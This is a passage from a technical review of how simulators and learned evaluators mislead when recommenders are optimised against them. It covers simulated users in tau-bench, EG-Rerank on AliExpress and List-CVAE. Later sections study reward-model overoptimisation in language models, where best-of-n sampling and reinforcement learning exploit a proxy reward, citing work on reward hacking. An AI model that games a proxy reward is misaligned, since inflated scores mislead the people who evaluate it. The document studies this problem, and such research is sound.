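Tests with controlled users can show that a method fails under known conditions, which is a good reason to drop or repair it. Showing that a particular generator will please a particular shop's customers still requires testing it with those customers.

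### When language models play the users

Language models can also play users in a conversation, instead of choosing between slates. The model receives a description of a customer and talks to the system under test. Such a simulator needs no click logs, and its training on human writing might make it more realistic than a formula. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) noted that few studies had directly compared simulated and human users in interactive settings. Two studies from 2026 had people and language models use the same system. Both use τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks such as returning an order or changing a flight. An AI agent consults a database and acts on the customer's requests, and a program then checks whether the database ended up in the right state.

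Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria and grouped them by age and by dialect or country, with about 40 people in most groups. Each person completed four of 18 retail tasks with an agent running on GPT-4o. Over all 115 retail tasks, changing only the simulated customer, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5, raised the same agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. Two agents tested with different simulated users are therefore not comparable unless their success rates differ by a large margin.

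The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with American participants. Its average with the simulated user was 50% by design, because Seshadri and colleagues had chosen three tasks at each of six levels of simulated success, from 0% to 100%. Although the averages are close, simulated and human success at a given level typically differed by 15.1 points. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks where it always failed with the simulated user, and 39.0% of the time on tasks with 60% simulated success.

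Part of that gap comes from selection, much like the optimiser's curse. Each task's simulated success rate comes from five runs, and the same runs determined the task's level. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 20%, it has a one-in-three chance of failing all five runs, which would put the task in the 0% group. New simulated runs on the tasks in that group would probably have produced some successes too.

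Selection can't explain the differences between groups of people, because everyone's results were compared with the same simulated runs. Among American participants, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English, with a typical gap of 11.7 points from the simulation. With speakers of African American Vernacular English, it succeeded 39.4% of the time, and the typical gap was 20.3 points. A simulated score can thus be reasonably accurate for some users but inaccurate for others.

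In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison, with 451 people and 31 simulated users on all 165 tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose language models that simulated users, reaching 77.8% with one of them. The agent wasn't tuned against any of the simulators, so optimisation can't explain the difference. The researchers attribute it to simulated customers being too easy to deal with. As a simulated customer, GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people, and brief in 1%, compared with 29%. Simulated customers also tended to give details such as order numbers at once, where a person might only ask for help with a return.

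Human behaviour also varies, which puts these gaps in proportion. Zhou, Sun and colleagues collected three separate batches of human conversations for every task. By a measure similar to Seshadri and colleagues', the batches differed from one another by 8.1 points. GPT-4o differed from people by 9.6 points, and the newer GPT-5.1 by 17.2. On task outcomes, some simulators therefore come close to a fresh sample of people, but a more capable model doesn't necessarily do so. In a small trial on 50 tasks, telling a model how people behave made some features of the conversation more human but increased the gap in outcomes from 18 to 29 points.

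The human participants also judged success differently from the benchmark. They rated 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failures as successful, and 33% of those it marked as successes as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Evaluators who rely on real users still have to decide which of their responses to count. A shop that tests slates, for example, must choose between clicks, purchases and what customers say afterwards.

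### Do the systems keep their order?

An inflation of 14 points would not affect the choice between two agents if it were the same for both. Neither study can establish whether it would be, because each used a single agent in its human experiment. The inflation may differ because, if simulated customers volunteer every detail, an agent that is bad at asking for missing information is not penalised. The simulator would then overrate that agent more than one that is good at asking.

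The evidence on ranking is mixed. According to *MirrorBench* (2026), the earlier SimulatorArena project found a strong correlation between human and simulated rankings of AI assistants, but only for mathematics tutoring and document writing. Its simulated users received profiles of the people they represented.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested whether the usual quality checks detect a simulator that ranks agents wrongly. They took real sessions in which people worked with AI agents on projects such as web apps and games, and had a language model replay each user with a new agent. They then introduced ten faults into the simulated users, for example by telling them to accept broken work, forget requirements or favour one agent. Three existing sets of checks each caught five or six of the faults. None caught the favouritism,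 although it changed the agents' scores and ranks, and simulated users told to approve broken work even received higher combined scores.

Their own set of checks caught all ten faults, which is less impressive because the same team chose the faults and designed the checks after seeing what the others missed. Their comparison of six simulators on 351 real sessions is more telling. SimulatorArena's simulator agreed best with a reference ranking of the agents, but a different simulator best matched the original users' behaviour. A simulator's resemblance to people is therefore not enough to show that it will rank systems correctly, or vice versa.

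Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend that developers compare many agents in simulation, have people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain, and report whether the ranking stays the same. This avoids repeating every simulated task with people.

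## Does a learned simulator rank the methods correctly?

A simulator that inflates scores can still rank two generators correctly if it inflates both scores equally. The optimiser's curse is a reason to expect unequal inflation, because only some methods search for high simulator scores.

*Beyond Independent Predictions* (2026) describes a generator paired with a learned evaluator as the industrial standard for reranking, but says researchers have focused on the generator and left the evaluator "significantly under-explored". Checking whether an evaluator ranks methods correctly requires a true score and a proxy score for each method. One study has both scores for the same lists. Another uses a learned evaluator on one data set and formulas on others, which allows a looser comparison.

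### A rule that checks the evaluator

Huzhang, Pang and colleagues (2020) introduced a reranker called EG-Rerank in *Beyond the Ground-Truth*, an earlier version of *AliExpress Learning-To-Rank*. They tested it in an artificial world where they could compute both scores. The world has 1,000 items, each described by 30 random numbers. A hand-written rule sets how likely a user is to click an item by adding two parts. The first comes from a neural network with fixed random weights and depends only on the item. The second depends on how much the item's numbers differ in direction from the average of the items above it.

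The evaluator learns from 300,000 random lists and the clicks that the rule produced on them, without access to the rule itself. It then predicts the expected clicks for any new list.

This task is easier than copying the formula behind List-CVAE's tests, where each item's effect on each other item was a separate random draw. Here similar items have similar effects, and the evaluator receives the same 30 numbers that the rule uses, so what it learns from one list carries over to others. Random lists also lack the gaps that a competent old system leaves in its logs. Huzhang and colleagues tested how much those gaps matter in the earlier version of the paper, using logs from a trained model in a small world of 30 items. The evaluator's errors were clearly larger over all possible lists than on held-out lists from the same logs.

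EG-Rerank fills a list from the top and learns from the evaluator's scores by reinforcement learning. The standard algorithm it builds on, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward a half-finished list will go on to earn. On their offline data the critic output random values, so EG-Rerank uses sampling instead. It completes the half-finished list several times, scores each completion with the evaluator, and calculates

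advantage = (score of this completion − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose four completions score 5.0, 5.4, 5.6 and 6.0 clicks. Their average is 5.5 and their standard deviation is 0.36, so the best completion has an advantage of about 1.4 and the worst has one of about −1.4. Each training step makes the choices that produced the best completion slightly more likely and those that produced the worst slightly less likely.

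### Ten methods, three scores

The table shows results for ten of the methods in the simulation, averaged over ten runs on independent data. ListMLE and GSF(10) are conventional rankers that learn to match logged clicks. Seq2Slate builds a list item by item but learns from the same clicks. PRM reads the whole candidate list, scores each item in that context and then sorts. GreedyE and the methods below it use the evaluator to build their lists.

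| Method | NDCG | Proxy score | True score | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListMLE | 0.973 | 5.605 | 5.567 | 0.04 |
| GSF(10) | 0.973 | 5.618 | 5.565 | 0.05 |
| Seq2Slate | 0.753 | 5.636 | 5.623 | 0.01 |
| PRM | 0.973 | 5.782 | 5.717 | 0.06 |
| GreedyE | 0.964 | 5.775 | 5.739 | 0.04 |
| SlateQ | 0.790 | 6.188 | 6.194 | −0.01 |
| Monte Carlo Control | 0.812 | 6.366 | 6.300 | 0.07 |
| PPO | 0.761 | 7.100 | 6.784 | 0.32 |
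| EG-Rerank | 0.699 | 7.365 | 6.962 | 0.40 |
| EG-Rerank+ | 0.692 | 7.368 | 6.973 | 0.40 |

EG-Rerank and its variant EG-Rerank+ come first on both the proxy score and the true score, but last on NDCG. Huzhang and colleagues compare whole rankings using the normalised Kendall distance, which is the share of pairs of methods that two scores put in opposite orders. A distance of 0 means identical rankings, 1 means reversed rankings, and guessing would give about 0.5. Across all the methods in the study, the distance to the true score is 0.099 for the evaluator and 0.730 for NDCG. Choosing the better of two methods by NDCG would therefore give the wrong answer nearly three times in four.

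Many of these pairs are easy to order, though. In 25 of the table's 45 pairs, one method is in the top half of the table and the other in the bottom half, and their true scores differ by at least 0.45 clicks. The evaluator orders all 25 correctly, while NDCG gets 22 wrong. These pairs are hardly independent tests, because they mostly repeat one finding, that methods which learn from the evaluator beat methods which imitate the logs, and that NDCG scores the imitators higher.

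The evaluator puts two of the remaining pairs in the wrong order. One pair is ListMLE and GSF(10), whose true scores are practically tied. In the other, PRM has the higher proxy score, but GreedyE's true score is higher by 0.022 clicks. Both differences are too consistent over the ten runs to be chance. The evaluator overrates PRM more than GreedyE, although PRM learned from clicks and GreedyE used the evaluator, so inflation can differ between methods for reasons other than optimisation against the evaluator. PRM also has a known weakness that may explain why its true score is lower than its proxy score. As *Beyond Independent Predictions* points out, such models score items in one order and then sort them into another.

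### How much of the gain is real

Huzhang and colleagues put little emphasis on how much the evaluator's error differs between methods. From ListMLE to EG-Rerank, the proxy score rises by 1.76 clicks but the true score by only 1.40, so about 21% of the apparent gain is illusory. The figure is similar in the earlier version of the paper, which used a separate simulation with 250,000 training lists. EG-Rerank's predicted gain over miDNN, a ranker trained with cross-entropy loss, was 1.62 clicks in that simulation, but its true gain was 1.23, or 24% less.

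Nearly all of the overstated improvement comes from the strongest methods. Moving from ListMLE to Monte Carlo Control adds 0.76 predicted clicks and 0.73 true ones. Moving from Monte Carlo Control to EG-Rerank adds another 1.00 predicted clicks but only 0.66 true ones, so about a third of the predicted gain is not real. Still, each step increases true clicks, and choosing the method with the highest proxy score would have selected the best method in the table.

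The experiment lacks the comparison needed to tell whether that would work in general. EG-Rerank has 0.34 clicks more inflation than Monte Carlo Control, so it could have a higher proxy score than a better method with less inflation. For example, a method with a true score of 7.2 and the same inflation as Monte Carlo Control would earn 0.24 more clicks than EG-Rerank, but its proxy score would be 7.27, below EG-Rerank's 7.36. The experiment included no such method. Every method with low inflation was at least 0.48 clicks worse than every method with high inflation, so unequal inflation exaggerated existing gaps but could not reverse any of them.

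EG-Rerank also did not search very hard by the standards of the earlier calculations. Huzhang and colleagues compared EG-Rerank+ with a brute-force method that draws k random lists and keeps the one with the highest evaluator score. The two performed about equally well at k = 500. On average, the best of k random lists ranks k/(k + 1) of the way from worst to best, or 500/501 here, so they conclude that EG-Rerank+ produces roughly the top 0.2% of lists.

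This figure needs a qualification. The best of 500 lists is chosen by proxy score, so it is in the top 0.2% by the evaluator's ranking but somewhat lower by the rule's. The comparison also helps to explain why the evaluator remained reliable. If one random list in 500 is as good as EG-Rerank's output, the evaluator was trained on about 600 lists, out of 300,000, that were equally good for their own sets of candidates. A generator that found lists of a quality absent from the training data would be a harder test.

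### What the discriminator changed

EG-Rerank+ adds a third network, the discriminator, to keep the generator near lists that the evaluator knows. The discriminator learns to tell logged lists from generated ones. It reads a list from the top, gives each item a score for how much the list so far resembles a logged one, and adds up these scores. The generator's reward for placing an item then becomes

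reward = evaluator's prediction for the item + c × discriminator's score for the item

where the constant c sets how much resemblance counts. As the generator improves, the discriminator keeps training on its new output, so the generator can't satisfy it once and then drift away. The idea comes from generative adversarial imitation learning, a method for training a system to behave like recorded examples.

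Inflation, the gap between the proxy score and the true score, is only slightly smaller for EG-Rerank+ (0.396) than for EG-Rerank (0.403). EG-Rerank+ also has a slightly higher proxy score, whereas a discriminator that guarded against inflation should lower it. Variation between runs could easily produce a difference in inflation this small. The earlier version shows a similar drop, from 0.380 to 0.373, so the effect may be real, but it removes under 2% of the inflation.

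The true score also rises slightly, by 0.011 clicks. Huzhang and colleagues had not expected a generator with a mixed reward to score higher with the evaluator. They conjecture that the discriminator confines the search to a more regular region, where the generator finds better solutions. If so, the discriminator mainly helps with training.

The simulation was a poor test of the discriminator's other purpose. Its training lists were random, so every order of a set of items was equally likely and no single list looked out of place. The discriminator could only detect patterns that the generator repeated too often. Logged lists in a real shop come from a working search engine and have much more in common, and there the discriminator did change what the generator produced. In a plot of lists for the search "phone screen protectors", the EG-Rerank+ lists are closer to the logged lists than the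 EG-Rerank lists are, although the plot leaves out the 20% of lists furthest from the centre of each group. The plot does not show whether the evaluator scored the EG-Rerank+ lists more accurately.

### Live tests on AliExpress

Huzhang and colleagues then tested their models on the search pages of AliExpress, Alibaba's international shopping site. The main measure was the conversion rate, which is purchases divided by customers who arrive. Before each test, a separately trained evaluator with the same design as the one used in training predicted which model would do better. Each test ran for more than a week, and each model served about ten million pages a day.

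| Comparison | Evaluator's predicted gain | Measured gain in conversion rate |
|---|---|---|
| RankNet over no reranking | 15.2% | 5.96% |
| EG-Rerank over RankNet | 9.94% | 2.22% |
| EG-Rerank+ over EG-Rerank | 0.81% | 0.63% |

The RankNet ranker in this comparison was carefully tuned and had the best live results of any earlier reranking method on the site. EG-Rerank's 2.22% gain is more impressive because it updated once a day, while RankNet updated almost in real time. EG-Rerank beat RankNet on 13 of 14 days.

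The evaluator correctly predicted the winner in all three comparisons, including the close one between EG-Rerank and EG-Rerank+. This is better evidence than the simulation in one respect, because the purchases came from real customers. But guessing would get all three right one time in eight. Live tests are expensive, so only models with a significant offline improvement reached one, and the results don't show whether the evaluator rejected any good models.

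The predicted gains are less reliable than the predicted winners, at 2.6, 4.5 and 1.3 times the measured gains. Some difference is expected, because the evaluator predicts purchases per list and the conversion rate counts purchases per customer. The overstatement is largest for EG-Rerank against RankNet, where only EG-Rerank had trained on an evaluator's scores. Unequal inflation of the two models' scores would produce this pattern. However, the evaluator also overstated RankNet's gain over no reranking, even though RankNet had not trained on an evaluator.

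A fourth comparison, which appears only in the earlier version of the paper, shows how unstable the predictions were. The measured gains were reasonably consistent. EG-Rerank gained 2.2% over RankNet, and EG-Rerank+ gained another 0.6% over EG-Rerank, which implies a gain of about 2.9% for EG-Rerank+ over RankNet. A direct test found 2.3%. The predicted gains for the same two steps were 9.9% and 0.8%, which imply 10.8%, but the evaluator's direct prediction was 2.1%. A developer deciding whether a small improvement justifies running a slower model would need more dependable predictions.

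Even so, the evaluator did much better than the ranking metric the team had been using, *group AUC* (GAUC). For each page on which someone bought something, GAUC measures how often the model scored a purchased item above an unpurchased one. If a customer bought the product that the model scored second out of five, that product outscored three of the other four, so the page counts as 0.75. Random scores would average 0.5.

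The offline version uses purchases from the old order of the page. RankNet had an offline GAUC of 0.783 and EG-Rerank only 0.512, hardly better than random, although customers bought more from EG-Rerank's pages. The online version uses purchases made after the model has reordered the page, which ought to be fairer. In August 2019, Huzhang and colleagues compared three strategies over four days of live traffic:

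| | Online GAUC | Conversion rate relative to strategy 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 0.786 to 0.794 | 0% |
| Strategy 2 | 0.786 to 0.793 | −0.49% to +0.72% |
| Strategy 3 | 0.797 to 0.805 | −7.25% to −10.13% |

Strategy 3 had the best online GAUC on all four days but lost 7 to 10% of conversions. To illustrate how this can happen, the paper describes a hypothetical model that puts its one best guess at the top of the page and fills the rest with irrelevant products. Customers rarely buy the irrelevant products, so when a sale occurs, the model has almost always scored the purchased product highest. GAUC also leaves out pages without a purchase, so a strategy's score doesn't fall when customers find nothing worth buying and leave.

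This shows that a metric can mislead even when it is based on real users' responses. The online GAUC uses no simulator or extrapolation, but it measures how well a model predicts purchases on its own pages, not how many purchases those pages produce. The evaluator predicts the number of purchases directly, so it should give a page of irrelevant products a low score, provided it has learned how such pages affect sales. Huzhang and colleagues report no evaluator score for strategy 3. Scoring it would have been a harder test of the evaluator than any of the comparisons in which it ranked the winning method first.

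### Films judged by a network, invented users by a formula

A study by Liu and colleagues includes List-CVAE itself. They had noticed that List-CVAE, with its usual training weights, tends to produce the same few slates repeatedly. Their alternative, Pivot-CVAE, first chooses one item, the pivot, for the top position and then fills the other positions to suit it. Replacing the pivot with a random similar item makes the slates more varied. The best-scoring version does this only during training.

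For MovieLens, another network, called the response model, simulates the users. Each user's ratings were divided into slates of five films, and ratings of 4 or 5 were counted as clicks. The response model was trained on these data to predict clicks for any slate, and its predictions served as the "ground truth".

They also ran three simulations with 3,000 items and 1,000 users, where a formula gives the true score directly:

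P(click) = match + position effect + ρ × interaction

The formula keeps the result between 0 and 1. The match measures how well the item suits the user. The position effect averages +0.2 at the top of the slate and −0.2 at the bottom, and varies from user to user. The interaction makes each item's appeal depend on the average features of the whole slate, and ρ sets the strength of the interaction. To keep the formula realistic, Liu and colleagues drew user and item features from distributions with the same means and variances as those in the MovieLens response model.

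The main baseline in all four tests is matrix factorisation, a standard ranker that represents each user and item by a short list of numbers and scores items one at a time. Each method's score in a test is its expected number of clicks out of five.

| | MovieLens (learned) | ρ = 0 (formula) | ρ = 0.5 (formula) | ρ = 5 (formula) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 3.246 | 3.353 | 3.870 | 4.961 |
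| List-CVAE | 3.579 | 3.237 | 3.924 | 4.971 |
| Pivot-CVAE | 3.376 | 3.274 | 3.934 | 4.944 |
| List-CVAE's lead over matrix factorisation | 0.33 | −0.12 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

List-CVAE has a large lead when a network scores the slates, and a small lead or none when a formula does. But a large lead was unlikely with two of the three formulas. With ρ = 0, items don't affect each other, so a good ranker should win. With ρ = 5, matrix factorisation gets 4.961 clicks out of five, which leaves only 0.039 to gain, and List-CVAE gains about a quarter of that. Only the test with ρ = 0.5 has both interactions to exploit and room to improve, and there List-CVAE's lead is about a sixth of its lead on MovieLens.

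These results could mean that the response model overrated List-CVAE by about a quarter of a click, or that the choice of items mattered more to MovieLens users than to the users in the simulations. There is some evidence for the second explanation. Liu and colleagues also tested a version of matrix factorisation that replaces the first item with a random similar one. This change lowered its score by 0.30 clicks on MovieLens, but by only 0.04 to 0.12 in the simulations. Both versions are rankers that learned from individual ratings, so there is no special reason to expect the response model to overrate either. The larger gaps on MovieLens may therefore have little to do with slate generators.

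The data differ in other ways too. The MovieLens slates contain films that people had chosen to rate, while the simulated slates contain invented items. Liu and colleagues balanced both datasets so that slates with many clicks were not too rare, but for MovieLens they did this by repeating slates, which gives a network more chances to memorise them. With so many differences, the contrast between 0.33 and 0.05 is only suggestive.

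### How a generator could gain an unfair lead without chasing the score

List-CVAE does not train on the response model's predictions, so any inflation on MovieLens must have another source. One possible source is the stopping rule. At each setting they tried, Liu and colleagues trained List-CVAE and Pivot-CVAE until the expected clicks predicted by the response model converged, but they stopped the rankers when ranking performance converged on validation data. Only the generators' stopping rule therefore depended on the score used in the final comparison. This is harmless in the simulations, where that score is the true one. On MovieLens it could favour the response model's errors, but waiting for a score to level off is a much weaker form of selection than picking its highest value, and it is unlikely to account for a lead of 0.33.

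Shared data may matter more. If one user happened to give five mediocre films good ratings, a flexible response model could memorise that combination and predict close to five clicks for it. List-CVAE could learn to produce the same combination when asked for a slate with five clicks, because it was trained on the same slate and ratings. The proxy score would then be high regardless of how much the user would enjoy those films. A ranker that scores films separately would not have this advantage.

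Results on Yoochoose, the shopping data also used for List-CVAE, suggest that response models of this kind can memorise logged slates. Liu and colleagues found that the predicted number of purchases for a logged slate was usually very close to the number recorded. Purchases are partly random, so an accurate prediction of the average should often differ from the outcome of a single showing. Replacing one of the five items changed the predictions substantially, and after three replacements the predictions were similar to those for random slates. A network that had memorised the logged slates would behave this way, although shoppers may really be that predictable and that sensitive to single items.

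Any such error is more serious because List-CVAE recommends so few films to each user. Matrix factorisation always recommends the same five films to a given user, or 0.3% of the catalogue, and List-CVAE's slates for one user cover only 0.4%, even over many draws. List-CVAE's score for each user therefore depends on a handful of films, and if the response model overrates them, drawing more slates will not reveal the error.

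The held-out ratings also support this conclusion, but they don't prove it. Liu and colleagues measured a hit rate against the films that users rated highly in the test data. On MovieLens it is 0.0330 for matrix factorisation and 0.0041 for List-CVAE, an eightfold difference. They consider ranking metrics unfair to generators, because generators explore good slates outside the test data. That doesn't explain the gap well, because List-CVAE explores very little on MovieLens. It explores more in every simulation, yet there the two methods' hit rates are nearly equal.

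Matrix factorisation may have had a different advantage. It trained on random films as negative examples, so it also learned which films a user is likely to rate at all, and only rated films can count as hits. List-CVAE may have recommended excellent films that few people had seen. The response model has the least data on those films, so its high scores for them most need checking.

On MovieLens, the generators beat the rankers, as they do when the formula includes interactions. This shows only that the response model's predictions depend on the combination of items in a slate. Liu and colleagues conclude that real users' responses depend on it too. But the five films in a MovieLens slate were never offered together, so the usual reasons for interactions, such as two similar products competing for a click, hardly apply. A user's mood or recent viewing might still link one rating to the next.

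Liu and colleagues could have tested this directly with little extra work. They had already generated 100,000 training slates from each formula and designed a network for the response model. If they had trained that network on the simulated slates and scored every method with both the network and the formula, they could have seen how much of List-CVAE's lead the network creates. They saw no need to train it because the formula could already score any slate.

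## When does further optimisation lower the true score?

In the artificial world built to test EG-Rerank, stronger optimisation increased inflation but also true clicks. That test compared finished generators, so it doesn't show whether longer training would eventually have lowered the true score. Detecting a reversal requires measuring both the simulator's score and the true score at many points during optimisation. The most detailed measurements of this kind come from research on language models, where researchers have used a design much like distilling a hand-written user model.

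### A large model in place of people

Companies often improve a language model with a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new ones. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when optimisation against a reward model goes too far. Human judges would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in their place. They used it to score 100,000 pairs of answers and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing.

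Each small model gives a proxy score, and the gold model gives the true score for any answer. For slates, a hand-written formula gives the true score.

Gao and colleagues optimised a language model against the small reward models by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward-model score.

The table shows the answers that best-of-n sampling with a 12-million-parameter reward model selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

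| Candidates | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

With ten candidates the system selects the right answer, but with 100 it selects a tornado instead. The gold score later recovers, so results on a single prompt can be erratic. The gold model also mistakenly scores the pothole above the sponge. The experiment measures how far optimisation departs from the gold model's scores, and people might judge the same answers differently.

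### Where the gold score peaks

Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rises, peaks and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues measure the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised model and the original one. This is the average logarithm of the density ratio, taken over the optimised model's answers. For best-of-n sampling they calculate it as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 for 100 candidates and 10.0 for 60,000. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

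Best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation pulls it down. Their values depend on the reward model and on the method of optimisation. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. (One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the height of the best-of-n peak, but it is the distance at which the peak occurs. The height is α²/(4β).)

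The formulas also imply how much of the peak gain remains at other distances:

| Distance d, relative to the peak | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 0% | 61% |

The top of each curve is fairly flat, so stopping slightly too late loses little of the gain. If the best-of-n peak comes at 100 candidates, choosing the best of 60,000 would still keep 56% of the peak gain, and losing all of it would take about 5 million candidates. Reinforcement learning has no such natural limit on over-optimisation, because each training step starts from the model the previous step produced.

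Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then accurately predicted the gold scores for up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula fits well over the range they studied, but it can't be correct very close to the start of optimisation, where its slope is infinite.

The two methods should not be compared by KL divergence. Reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL divergence for the same improvement, partly because training can change a model in ways that affect neither score. The two methods look much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores. Reinforcement learning has the larger gap between proxy and gold scores at first, but its gold score eventually peaks higher.

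In the earlier example with independent, normally distributed noise, the true score rose more slowly than the proxy score but never fell. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the slower rise to such noise, and the eventual fall in the true score mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model that has seen only cases where longer answers were better may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Heavy-tailed noise could also produce a fall, so the curve alone does not establish the cause.

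### What a better proxy changes

Larger reward models reached higher gold scores before the decline began. In the reinforcement-learning runs, α could be held constant across sizes while β fell smoothly as reward-model size increased. Small reductions in β have a large effect because the peak depends exponentially on α/β. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20 and raises the peak gain from 1.36 to 1.79.

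The improvement was gradual across proxies with between 1/2,000 and half as many parameters as the gold model, with no size at which a proxy suddenly became safe. A distilled simulator can therefore be useful without being a faithful copy of the user model, but a rougher copy allows less optimisation before the true score falls.

More data also raised the gold score and reduced inflation, except below about 2,000 comparisons, where reward models of every size did little better than chance. Guessing would give a test loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, and four passes barely improved it, to 0.684. Using 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

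Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out data withstand optimisation equally well, whatever combination of size and data produced that loss. If so, held-out error would help in choosing between simulators, even though it guarantees little about any one of them. But Gao and colleagues' held-out comparisons came from the same language model they then optimised. A recommender's logs usually come from an older system, so held-out error on those logs may be a less reliable guide for a new generator.

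Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not exploit the proxy faster. It started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, with nearly the same inflation of the proxy score. They tested only these two sizes, so the pattern may not hold more widely.

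### How much search a data set can support

The 2022 study did not find a clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one after repeating the design with newer models. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then selected from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. They found that the highest gold score reached during the search follows

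peak gain = a + b × √(log M)

where M is the number of comparisons. This means slowly diminishing returns. Going from 3,000 to 30,000 comparisons adds 0.38 × b to the peak, and going from 30,000 to 300,000 adds 0.34 × b. The trend survived when random noise flipped a third of the labels, although the fit was looser.

The exact shape of the curve is less certain than the diminishing returns. For the smallest proxy without label noise, the formula explains 99.2% of the variation between ten training runs, but a version with log M in place of √(log M) explains 99.0%. The square root has a clearer advantage for the larger proxies when the labels have no noise. The variety of prompts and the length of training also grew with M, so either may explain part of the gain. Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons and each training step used 600, so the smallest data set covered two prompts and allowed one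 step, while the largest covered 1,000 prompts and allowed 500 steps.

Aouad and colleagues also derive a limit on the true gain in a simplified world, where each answer's true score is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the permitted KL divergence, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit has two parts because either K or the amount of comparison data can be the constraint. A small K keeps the system close to its original behaviour, however much comparison data it has. When K is large, the limit depends on the number of comparisons, M. These involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. Nothing is known about the rest, so the system can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. The average maximum of that many normal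 draws is below σ × √(2 × log(1 + 2pM)).

They also prove that suitable data can support about 1/√2 of this limit when K and the data set are large. That gap leaves a wide range for the length of the search. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, further search stops helping somewhere between about 2,000 and 1.6 million candidates. The simplified world also excludes the information that data about one slate carry about others when slates share items, as real ones do.

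The theory explains why the true score should stop rising but not why it should fall. The proof assumes a proxy that gives each answer its expected true score given all the data. For any method of selecting answers, this proxy's scores equal the true scores on average, so there is no inflation, and more search leads to a plateau. The fall in real experiments must come from the ways a trained network differs from this ideal proxy.

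A developer would also struggle to stop at the measured peak. Aouad and colleagues find the peak by comparing gold scores across numbers of candidates, and they can do this only because their gold model can score every answer. They leave tests with people and with further training of the language model to future work.

### The same curve without a reward model

A reversal can also occur without a separate reward model. *Direct alignment* methods train a language model on preference data without one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning formula above also fits these methods. The paper uses the trained model's win rate against answers in a data set, as judged by GPT-4, in place of the gold score.

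The formula has half the error of a parabola in KL divergence, but a parabola in d, the shape that fits best-of-n sampling, fits about as well as the formula. The evidence that the true score rises and then falls is therefore stronger than the evidence for either formula. Correcting for answer length did not remove the fall and may have made it worse, although length is one of the simplest features for a model to exploit.

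A later survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the same problem in reinforcement learning, direct alignment and selection among finished answers. Another model supplied the true score in the experiments above, so they give good evidence about how learned proxies fail to match a more capable judge, but weaker evidence about how large the loss would be with real users.

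### Do molecule generators exploit one classifier?

Drug designers face a similar problem when they use a generator to propose new molecules. A classifier predicts whether a molecule will act on a chosen protein, and the generator searches for molecules that the classifier scores highly. A laboratory test would give the true score, but making each molecule is slow and expensive.

Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, tested whether generators exploit peculiarities of one classifier. For each of three target proteins, they split the data in half and trained three classifiers. One guided the generator. The *model control* was trained on the same half with a different random seed, and the *data control* was trained on the other half. Each classifier was a random forest, a collection of decision trees, and its score was the share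 of trees that classified a molecule as active.

The guiding classifier's score rose more than both control scores with all three generators tested. If the generators were finding features that really make molecules active, all three scores should have risen together. *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary of the study, reports that the gap was larger for the data control than for the model control, and that the data control score sometimes fell while the guiding score rose.

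This apparent reversal is measured with the data control, which is another proxy and was trained on only a few hundred molecules. A fall in its score suggests that the molecules are getting worse, but doesn't measure their true quality.

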